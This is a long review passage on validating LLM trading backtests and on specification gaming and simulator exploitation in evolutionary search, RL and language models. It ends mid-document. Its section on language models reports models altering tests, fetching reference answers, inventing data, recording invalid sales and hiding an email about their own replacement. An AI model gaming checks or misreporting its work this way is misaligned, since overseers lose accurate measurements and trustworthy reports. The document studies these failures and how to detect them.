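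The drop after the cutoff is weak evidence by itself. Only 137 announcements came after it, so the difference of 5.9 percentage points is just 1.2 standard errors. A model can also beat a coin toss without remembering anything, for instance by expecting growth in most years. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models whose training text ended before the events in question. Given only a date and asked about economic growth, these models reached an AUC of up to 0.64. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 Luna's AUC on the earlier earnings announcements was 0.61. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but 0.5 is the wrong baseline. Even compared with models that could not have seen the events, Arunkumar and colleagues found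 that most modern models recall which years had strong growth.

Wang's results for an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash are more convincing, because the agent judged the same announcements with and without the company's name. Before the training cutoff, it earned 32.6 basis points per announcement with the name and 1.4 without, a gap that a good year in the market can't explain. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 with the name and did worse than without it.

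Models do not always use what they remember. For the other three models in that comparison, the name changed the result by no more than 7 basis points. In the benchmark study, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022 without seeing any data, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. Yet adding the real names did not improve its forecasts from market data. A memory test therefore reveals a risk, but does not measure how much a particular backtest is inflated.

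### A search with approved features and a full log

Gencay built a search in which the language model cannot request future data. The model assembles a strategy by calling tools instead of writing code. The tools add a feature, such as the return over the past 252 days, combine features into a signal, or choose a type of portfolio. A program checks every call against a register of approved features and returns an error if the call is invalid. The simulator trades one day after each signal, picks the 200 most heavily traded stocks using only past volumes, and charges for commissions, spreads, price impact and borrowed shares. A log records every scored strategy, and the number of entries sets the threshold for the deflated Sharpe ratio.

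The checks also made the search more productive. In the main experiment, 99 of GPT-4.1's 100 proposals were valid. When a model wrote whole strategies without such checks along the way, all 60 proposals contained invalid features or settings.

Statistical tests alone would not have been enough. The model could not write a strategy that received the next day's return, so Gencay wrote one by hand. Its Sharpe ratio of nearly 35 was too high to be luck, so its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. The test cannot detect whether a strategy used information that a trader would not have had.

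The strategy that won the honest search traded against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 in sample to 0.18 on the held-out years. The number and spread of the 102 logged trials put the threshold at 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, too low to pass. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy returned 4.7%, while an equal-weight portfolio of the stocks returned 40.8%. The probability of backtest overfitting was only 1%, because the winner kept outranking the other candidates, most of which lost money.

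A second search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 found a strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all found strategies that trade when prices become more volatile. All five made money on the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but none passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test.

Gencay calls a strategy certified when the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio lies above zero. None of the strategies that agents found met this standard. Two passive portfolios met it in a separate experiment on 39 exchange-traded funds, with a test window from 2017 to 2025. A fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal mix of the 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46).

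The four-year window was too short to confirm a real but modest edge. Over four years, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, so a strategy needs a ratio of about 1 to confirm an edge. The passive stock portfolios, at 0.60 and 0.67, would have fallen short too. The five volatility strategies may therefore have had a real edge that a longer test might have shown.

With nine years of data, the bar falls to a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.7, which is still high. A well-known strategy that holds funds whose prices have been rising returned 55% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but the interval for that ratio ran from −0.13 to 1.24. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the same period, so a profit alone proves little. Stocks and gold also did very well from 2017 to 2025, which puts any strategy that sometimes stays out of the market at a disadvantage. Gencay's gold-trading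 rules lost 13% while gold rose 257%. The certificates for the passive portfolios show that holding these assets was profitable in that period, but not that timing the market never works.

Two leaks remained possible in the stock experiments. Gencay took the stocks from a current list, with only eight that had dropped out during the period, and argues that this favours active strategies and so makes their rejection more credible. But the list also favours buying and holding the same stocks, which makes the comparison less clear. The second possible leak is the language model's memory, which the register cannot block. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025 and was probably trained on text about much of the test period. Any effect should have helped its strategies, so this leak does not explain their failure.

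### Checking dates by program

A register of approved features works when the developer supplies the data, but an agent that collects its own data from the web needs a check on what it delivers. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents and a language model without tools in 150 sessions. A second language model played an investor who had a strategy in mind and revealed its details only when asked. The agent had to find the data, write the backtest and use nothing dated after a given cutoff.

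Programs then inspected the files, and a single row dated after the cutoff meant failure. Every trade had to come on a later day than its signal, and any company accounts used to decide on a purchase had to be public by then. The programs also recalculated the returns from the list of trades and compared them with the agent's report.

None of the 150 sessions passed. The simulated investor was satisfied with 35, but 15 of those used data from after the cutoff or filled a trade too early. In 29, the agent left out the list of trades or the prices, so nobody could check its reported returns. A language model acting as judge would have accepted 17 of the 35, because it read the conversation and the report but did not recompute the results. Of the 120 sessions by agents with tools, 55 passed the check on data dates and 63 the check on trade timing. Some failures may reflect missing files rather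 than leakage, since the programs gave no credit for work they could not check.

The total was zero partly because the test was strict. Two checks for complete records failed almost every session, and two sessions would have passed without them. About 70% of the agents' turns hit a five-minute limit. The tasks were still possible, since an agent that kept notes between attempts and received feedback on each attempt eventually passed all ten, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

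Wang's benchmark uses a different check that doesn't require anyone to guess where a leak might be. It replays the agent's recorded answers on a copy of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent received up to that day changes, information from the future must have reached it. Wang tested the check by planting 48 leaks, such as showing evening headlines too early or revealing the next day's return. When the chosen days were at fixed points in each period, the check missed 12 leaks, all in 2026. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and none of the chosen days in 2026 was a decision day. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 leaks.

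### Keeping memory out

Neither of these checks can detect an outcome stored in the language model. The simplest remedy is to hide names and dates. Wang replaced company names with codes, removed dates and rescaled prices. In the earnings study, a scan of 4,830 prompts found no remaining tickers, company names or dates. A model may still recognise a famous event, such as the crash of March 2020, from the price movements alone.

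Hiding names also removes knowledge that a trader could legitimately use, such as what the company sells. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) credits Glasserman and Lin with using anonymised headlines to separate hindsight from this knowledge. Wang tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on events after its training cutoff, so it had no outcomes to remember. Names still improved its choices of which stocks to buy after bad news by 2.43 percentage points over 20 days. Names also made agents invest more. In the benchmark, the version with names was more exposed to the market in 38 of 43 pairs. The gap between runs with and without names is therefore only a rough measure of memory.

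A model trained only on text from before 2020 cannot have learned about that year's crash, provided its training texts are dated correctly. Using such a model is the cleanest way to test on old data, but each test period needs a suitably old model. The result also applies to that older model, but a trader would probably want to use a newer one. Older models are still useful as a baseline, as in the work of Arunkumar and colleagues.

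Testing a current model only on events after its cutoff avoids both problems but leaves little data. The earnings study had 75 announcements that came after every model's cutoff. Buying before every one of them lost an average of 61.2 basis points per announcement. One of 34 agent versions made a profit at least two standard errors above zero, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues note that a worse result after the cutoff does not prove that the earlier profits came from memory, because the market may also have changed.

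### Live arenas

In a live arena, agents trade on prices and news as they arrive, so information from the future can't leak. But nobody can rerun a live test such as LiveTradeBench's 50 days, so models released later can't be tested live on the same days. The tests also tend to be small. Agent Market Arena covered two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. Trading on live data can still be unrealistic. LiveTradeBench left out fees and spreads and DeepFund left out transaction fees, according to Xu and colleagues.

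A ranking by returns may also reward whichever agent held the most stock while prices rose. To separate this exposure from skill, Wang fits an equation to an agent's daily returns:

r = α + β₁·market + β₂·size + β₃·growth + β₄·momentum + ε

Here r is the agent's return above that of Treasury bills. The four factors are the returns from holding the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners, the last three measured relative to other stocks. Each β measures how strongly the agent's returns follow a factor, and ε is daily noise. α, or alpha, is the average return that the factors don't explain, which may come from skill.

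Wang applied the equation to 91 backtests of agents based on six language models. No run had a significant alpha, and in the median run the four factors accounted for 78% of the return. A single run is a weak test, because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so a positive alpha would have to exceed roughly 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In 2022 all six models lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund, but they kept more than half their money out of stocks, so the smaller losses are not evidence of skill.

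Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same industry sector. The agents' real trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7. An arena that runs each model only once could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

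### What published studies report

Most published results can't be checked for these errors. Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of language models in trading against six criteria. No study fully documented the timing of its information, its trading costs, what its models might have memorized, how it chose its assets, or how it selected the final version. Of the 16 studies to which the memorization criterion applied, 11 disclosed nothing about it. It is unclear how many studies met the sixth criterion, testing in more than one kind of market, because the review's text counts four as adequate and its table counts six.

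Nguyen and Pham similarly found that none of eight systems with published performance figures met more than two of their five standards. They also describe a retest of FinMem, an agent with layered memory, in which a 23% return on Microsoft stock became a 22% loss. The retest changed the dates slightly and added trading costs, so it shows that the original result was fragile but not that it came from a leak.

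*Agentic Trading* gives a more favourable picture. Of 80 systems, 50 reported a split that kept past and future data apart, and 48 reported how they chose their stocks or dealt with survivorship. However, the survey counts a practice if a study reports it at all, whereas Xu and colleagues require the study to report every element of it. Most of the 80 studies also come from a search covering March to September 2026. Among the 19 from the earlier search, only two reported such a split and one reported how it handled its stock list. Reporting may have improved, but the survey's team used different methods to find the two groups and checked them in different depth. Both reviews judge what a study reports, so a poorly documented study may still have run a backtest free of future information.

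## Strategies that exploit faults in a simulator or its scoring

A simulator can contain a fault for years without anyone noticing, because people mostly use it in ordinary ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary search that a team at the University of Freiburg ran on an Atari game people had played for decades. The search found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and the points kept coming. The record for such programs rose from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

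A search tries millions of actions, most of them pointless, so it reaches situations that ordinary tests miss because no tester expected them. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their set-up performed as many actions per second as 3,000 human players. When an odd action happens to raise the score, the search repeats and refines it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes language models that found loopholes by chance during training and then used them more and more because they were rewarded for it.

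The score also does not distinguish rules the designers chose from accidental ones. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, suggests that a low-fidelity simulator is reliable only for motions similar to those its builders measured. The score can reward a policy for leaving that range, because the simulator cannot penalise effects it does not model.

Specification gaming means scoring well on a task as literally specified without doing what its designers wanted. When the high score depends on an incorrect model of how the world behaves, researchers also call it model exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results, separates faults in the score from faults in the simulated environment. The distinction is loose because designers can often fix the same exploit by changing either the score or the environment.

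### Errors in the physics

Sims, in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, reported in 1994 on simulated animals, built from blocks, that evolved to swim, walk and jump. His first simulator computed motion with Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant for a short time step and then recalculates them. The small error in each step matters little for slow movements. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring f times a second, each step of h seconds multiplies the energy by

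1 + (2πfh)²

With a time step of one millisecond, a simulated weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, although its true energy never changes. If it bounces ten times a second, its energy grows about 51-fold each second.

Some swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures evolved physically plausible ways of moving after Sims corrected the simulator.

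A later project evolved soft robots to travel across the ground. To save computing time, its simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to be tiny. During a large step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator registered contact, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. These pushes made the robot vibrate and drift along quickly. The researchers set a larger minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed the rule for the time step.

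*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents that played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The researchers wanted competition to produce increasingly skilful use of these objects. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. After 380 million games, the seekers began climbing from a ramp onto a box and riding the box to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it took the box along.

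A graph of the scores might not have revealed the surfing, since a new skill does not necessarily change a team's reward when the other team is also adapting. The researchers saw it in the agents' behaviour, although the statistics on box movement rose only slightly. They left the rule in place, and the hiders responded by locking every box before building a shelter. The fault did little harm in a study of competition, but a robot trained this way would have learned a useless skill.

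### Missing limits

In early versions of the same game, the arena had no edges, and the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and back away behind it forever. The scoring worked correctly, because they did stay hidden. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, while a summary by Packt Hub says the behaviour appeared only in rare cases when there was no penalty for leaving. The two accounts may refer to different versions. The researchers added walls and a penalty. In the published version, the penalty was 10 points for straying too far outside an 18-metre square.

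Agents that controlled armies in the game StarCraft II also earned higher rewards by leaving the intended area. Because their rewards were rising, they seemed to be learning to fight as a team, as their designers wanted. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the zone where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary rules to prevent this.

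A simulation may also lack limits on side effects that the score doesn't measure. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned to keep the hot plasma in a fusion reactor stable. It worked on the real machine, but it relied partly on magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, and the team retrained the controller without access to those coils. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said that reinforcement learning exploits whatever it can "without the notion of whether it's a bug or whether it's intended". A more accurate model of the plasma would not have exposed this problem, because the strategy did control the plasma.

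### Scores that miss the task

GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In a third experiment, one program interfered with the material used for grading, and broken programs then received perfect scores. The researchers discovered this by inspecting the programs. They eventually got real repairs by revising the scores and forbidding certain actions.

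A scoring fault can depend on the setting as well as the score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers wanted an agent to finish the race and used the game's points as its score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues think the same scoring would probably not have led to endless circling on a course without the lagoon.

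### Specification gaming by language models

Language models have a much wider range of actions, especially when they can run code or search the web. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in late 2025 that evaluators had caught models altering tests, obtaining reference answers and looking up benchmark questions online. NIST judges such cases by what the evaluator intended. The score fails to measure the intended ability even if the model did not understand that it was breaking a rule.

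Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings with deliberate loopholes.

| Setting | Intended task | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers, then give each one a link for rating the conversation | Leaving out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
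| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which has an empty file | Inventing an answer for the empty task without reporting the problem |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email about a replacement for itself more often than one about replacing a different assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Write a correct program | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
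| Hard coding problems | Write a correct program | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Answer a question correctly | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, action rewarded | Choose the acceptable action | Choosing the unacceptable action because it brings a high reward |

All leading models in the study gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Across models, the rates were highest for the easy coding problems, the questions with revealed scores and the sales task.

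The study also compared four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so the largest increase would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the models before this training sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to use the loophole.

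When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve, the exploit rate in data entry fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for all the others. Explicitly forbidding the exploit brought the rate in sales close to zero but had less effect on the coding problems, and developers can only forbid exploits they already know about.

The eight settings are simple, and some are open to interpretation. A model that learns which wrong answer will score highly might take this as a request to give that answer. However, in most settings at least one model had a low rate, so it was possible to work out the intended behaviour. The study's leading models date from 2025, and the settings did not include long coding projects, so the rates do not carry over directly to newer agents doing such work.

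### What each check catches and misses

Watching a winning strategy run is often the quickest check, and it exposed the StarCraft agents when their scores looked good. But it works only if the viewer can recognise a bad solution. In a search for underground rock structures that would explain the echoes from controlled explosions, the best-scoring layouts delighted the experimenters until an expert in seismic data called them absurd. Watching is also less reliable when the viewer's judgement is the score. In one experiment, people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and judged which showed it grasping better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to see.

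Running the winning strategy in a second, independently written simulator can expose errors in the first that work in the strategy's favor. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested policies trained in world models, which are simulators learned from data. In some of these simulators, the robot fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but with the same policies in a physics engine, it fell in all 80. The simulators had been accurate on held-out recordings, but their 10,000 rows of training data contained no examples of falls.

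A second simulator won't reveal any fault it shares with the first, such as simulated motors that respond instantly. It also won't reveal scoring faults if both use the same score. The racing boat, for example, would keep circling even in a perfect copy of its game. If the two simulators disagree, either may be wrong. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) notes that even small modelling differences can greatly affect whether a policy transfers, so a sound policy might also fail the check. It adds that this sensitivity has led robotics teams to concentrate on a single "validation sim" whose transfer to hardware they already understand. Once that simulator is mature, supporting another often takes too many resources.

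Physical laws provide a check that does not require another simulator. For a robot on fixed ground or in still water, the total mechanical energy E can't rise by more than the work W that its motors do:

E(end) − E(start) ≤ W

Friction can only make the left side smaller. This test should catch the twitching swimmers and the vibrating soft robots, which gained energy from errors. It would miss box surfing if the simulator counted an agent's push on itself as work by a motor. Requiring an equal and opposite push on another object would catch the surfing, but it would also flag every ordinary step in that game, because the agents always move by pushing on themselves.

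Checking strategies against the limits of the equipment is useful too. In the fish study, a policy with direct control of the motor commanded oscillations too fast for the motor to reproduce. The researchers instead let the policy set only a few features of the swimming motion. They never ran the unrestricted policy on the real fish, so they could not say whether a better model of the water would also have solved the problem. Such checks cover only the limits that someone writes down. An evolutionary search for lens designs produced a system that met every formal requirement but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. Software has no law of energy conservation, but it often has similar rules. For example, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original, and GenProg's empty list would have failed that test.

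Testers can also change details that should not affect the result. Halving the time step in the spring example reduces the growth in the fast weight's energy from 51-fold to sevenfold per second. The time step is only a computing setting, so such a large change points to an error. The same method works for patterns in a task. One research team evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous, but the winners ignored the food entirely because edible and poisonous items always alternated. Putting the items in random order solved the problem. In one of IBM's experiments, models behaved safely when requests were written in one style and unsafely when they were written in another, which an audit in a single style would have missed.

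Varying a simulation's details does not remove an exploit that works in every variation. Box surfing still appeared when the hide-and-seek researchers randomised the rooms, walls and objects. A population of strategies can also adapt to the variation. The computer scientist Charles Ofria evolved small programs that copied themselves, and tried to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's fixed inputs. After Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and then multiplied faster. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing fast programs as they ran.

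Having a separate party write the scorer reduces the risk that one person's mistaken assumption enters both the search and its test, but the scorer can still be wrong. In one collaboration, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a computer scientist's team searched for arrangements with low energy. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the model wrongly scored as low in energy. A separate judge can also accept false claims in the material it judges. Dharna and colleagues describe a language model that wrote programming puzzles and another that labelled the skills each puzzle required. The puzzle-writing model added comments claiming skills that the code did not use, and the labelling model copied them into its labels. The researchers then showed the labelling model only the code. A separate scorer is most informative if the search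 has never received its scores, since repeated feedback would let the search adapt to the scorer's faults too.

### Repairing one fault at a time

Fixing one fault in a simulator may expose others. A search favors whatever scores highest, so it may not exploit a smaller loophole until someone closes the larger one. When the physicists changed their carbon model to stop atoms from overlapping, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

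Replacing a faulty score can introduce a new fault. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The best scores increased almost tenfold, but when he watched the creatures, he saw tall, top-heavy poles toppling over and swinging their feet into the air without jumping.

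A better search may exploit a fault in a simulator that many earlier searches missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent guided by a language model's judgments of progress found a way to pass without leaving the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like random other characters, until one looked like the Oracle and the scoring code accepted it. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, possibly because they explored less.

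Searches that find no exploit provide only limited reassurance. If 20 independent searches find none, the chance that another search of equal strength will find one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to a stronger search or one with new actions available.

### Using search to find bugs

The same persistence makes a search useful for testing software. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a control program to stop aircraft safely on a carrier. Almost at once, the search produced nearly perfect solutions to what should have been a hard problem, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the score recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot. The experiment led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs, an early contribution to what became search-based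 software engineering.

Bergdahl and colleagues at the games company Electronic Arts tested whether learned agents could find faults planted in small game levels. In one level, players could walk through a wall that should have been solid. Scripted testers followed precomputed paths and missed the gap, but agents trained to reach goals learned to go through it. In another level, the researchers found all five spots where a player could get stuck by looking at where agents ran out of time. They note that such agents start with no information about how people are meant to play, which is an advantage here. Planted faults in small levels are easier to find than unknown ones in a full game, and training took between 50 million and a billion frames. The researchers recommend using learned agents in addition to scripted tests. Developers of other simulators could similarly run a search that rewards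 breaking the energy limit, or finding actions for which two physics engines give different results, before they search for a strategy to use.

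## When a simulator ranks strategies in the wrong order

Even small errors in a simulator can mislead a search if they put a worse strategy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing two accounts of how the world behaves, the simulator's and the true one, with the same rewards in both. The pair is exploitable if some strategy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. An error that raises every score equally, like the shop's forgotten rent, doesn't make the pair exploitable.

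Suppose a machine earns $1 for every hour it runs and nothing after it breaks down. In the simulator, setting A is safe and setting B has a 1% chance per hour of breaking the machine. In reality, B is safe and A carries that risk. If each hour's income counts for 10/11 as much as the previous hour's, a machine that never breaks is worth 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …, or $11, and a machine on the risky setting is worth $10. The simulator therefore ranks A above B, although B is actually worth $1 more.

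| Strategy | Value in the simulator | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Always use setting A | $11 | $10 |
| Always use setting B | $10 | $11 |

The simulator's prediction for any single hour is off by only one percentage point, yet a search would choose the wrong setting.

### Why some pair is almost always reversed

A strategy can also mix its actions, for example by using setting A 70% of the time in one situation and 20% of the time in another. A search can adjust each of these probabilities slightly. If an adjustment raises the strategy's simulated value but lowers its real value, or the reverse, the simulator ranks the original and adjusted strategies in the wrong order.

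To avoid a reversal, a strategy's simulated and real values must rise and fall together under every small adjustment, and this must hold for every strategy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this happens only when the simulator and reality rank all strategies in the same order, or when one of them gives every strategy the same value. The proof relies on a strategy's value being a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities. If two functions of this kind rise and fall together in one small region, they must do so everywhere.

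The theorem requires a rich set of strategies, meaning one that contains at least one strategy together with all its sufficiently close variations. The theorem still applies when the search is limited to good strategies, because the set of all strategies within a given margin of the best is also rich. The set of strategies that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation is rich too. A fixed list of candidates, like the baker's 5,000 rules, is not rich, so a flawed simulator may happen to rank them all correctly.

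For some short lists of strategies, any simulator ranks the strategies correctly, even one whose predictions are completely wrong. In the paper's example of three strategies, one earns the full reward in every situation, one earns the reward in only some situations, and one never earns anything. There is no known general test for identifying such lists.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal affects which strategy a search picks. The two strategies may differ by a fraction of a cent, or both may be so poor that no search would keep either. Among strategies within $1 of the best, choosing the wrong one can't cost more than $1. A simulator can therefore be exploitable in the formal sense and still lead the search to an excellent strategy, so the practical risk depends on how large a reversal can be.

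### How far ahead a flawed simulator can look

Errors in a simulator accumulate as it predicts further into the future, so large reversals become possible when distant rewards matter. The paper calculates a safe horizon, the longest period over which a reversal larger than a chosen size is impossible:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

- H is measured in steps. The formula compares it with the task's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. In the machine example γ is 10/11, so the effective horizon is 11.
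- ε is the largest reversal that the user will tolerate. A reversal exceeds ε if the simulator puts one strategy ahead by more than ε and reality puts the other ahead by more than ε. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 per step.
- δ is the simulator's largest error in predicting a single step. For each situation and action, take the difference between the simulated and the true probability of every possible next state, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. δ is the highest result for any situation and action.

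With a tolerance ε of 1 and a model error δ of 0.01, the horizon H is 11. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101. A simulator must therefore be about 100 times as accurate to extend the horizon about tenfold at the same tolerance.

The formula comes from a limit on how much any strategy's value can differ between the simulator and reality. With an effective horizon of h steps, the difference is at most

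B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal larger than ε requires the errors in the two strategies' values to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. This can't happen if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives H. The machine example reaches the limit exactly, with h = 11, δ = 0.01 and a reversal of 1, so no better formula exists for the worst case.

A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes very strict over long periods, since it is one step's reward out of a possible 101. If the user instead tolerates a reversal of 10% of the highest possible value, the same limit allows about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001.

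Typical reversals can be much smaller than the worst case. The paper compares pairs of models with three states and an effective horizon of 10. For two exploitable pairs, the limits were 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest reversals among the strategies compared were 0.66 and 4.35. In another pair, the second model was a copy of the first with 30% of each prediction replaced by equal chances for all three states. Its δ was 0.14, but it ranked all the compared strategies correctly.

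The results assume a finite number of states and actions, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. They also assume that a strategy can observe the full state, which is rarely true of a trader or a customer-service agent. Even where the assumptions hold, nobody can calculate δ without knowing how reality behaves. A low average error on test data doesn't guarantee a low δ, because δ depends on the worst prediction. If a simulator is completely wrong about one action in one situation, δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is only two steps.

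### An agent that put out fireballs

Simulators learned from data, or world models, are likely to make such badly wrong predictions, because their data covers only situations that arose while it was being recorded. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a room from the game Doom. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a neural network to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. The agent then learned entirely inside this network. It scored one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100.

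In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they began to form. These tricks worked only in the learned simulator. Unusually, the agent received the network's internal memory as an input, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a harmless state.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the tricks less reliable by adding randomness to the predictions, a simple version of what robotics teams do when they randomise their simulators. A setting called temperature controlled how much randomness was added. They trained one agent at each of five temperatures and ran each agent 100 times in the original game.

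| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent earned a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge. Each agent's simulated score comes from a simulator at its own temperature, so the table doesn't show any single simulator ranking agents in the wrong order. But someone who chose by simulated score would have picked an agent that did worse in the original game than random play, which scored 210, and would have ranked the best agent fourth. Only the runs in the original game showed that 1.15 was the best temperature.

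Language models can also serve as learned simulators, for instance by generating the replies of a web service that an agent calls. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, describes "hallucination drift", in which the replies diverge from those of any real service as the agent explores situations that weren't in the simulator's training data. One remedy is to restrict the form of the replies, for example to code that a browser can display. Despite this risk, agents trained in a simulated environment did better on a benchmark of office tasks than agents trained in the real one, perhaps because the simulated replies were more consistent.

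### Short runs

One way to limit exploitation is to stop each simulated run before the errors grow. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) starts each run from a situation the agent actually encountered and simulates only a few steps. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real setting (here a physics engine), and the world model keeps learning from the results. On a task with a four-legged walker, this method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a standard method without a world model achieved in 3 million.

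For a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the simulated runs from one step to 15 during training, but single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps gave worse policies, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short runs, the hopper's simulated and real returns were closely correlated. Across the tasks, the world models tended to underestimate the real return, whereas policies exploiting the models' errors would produce overestimates.

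Short runs also have a drawback, because a one-step run can't show that an action leads to a fall two seconds later. The learner has to rely on a separate estimate of future reward, which can be wrong too. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses short runs to choose actions while the agent is operating. At each step, its planner improves five possible action sequences in a world model that looks three steps ahead, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. Such a planner can overestimate the reward after the third step, so it subtracts a penalty when several estimates of that reward disagree.

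*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses ADM-v2, a method that simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs well on popular benchmarks. Its longest runs helped most when penalties were strong and could do harm when they were light.

### Penalties for poorly known situations

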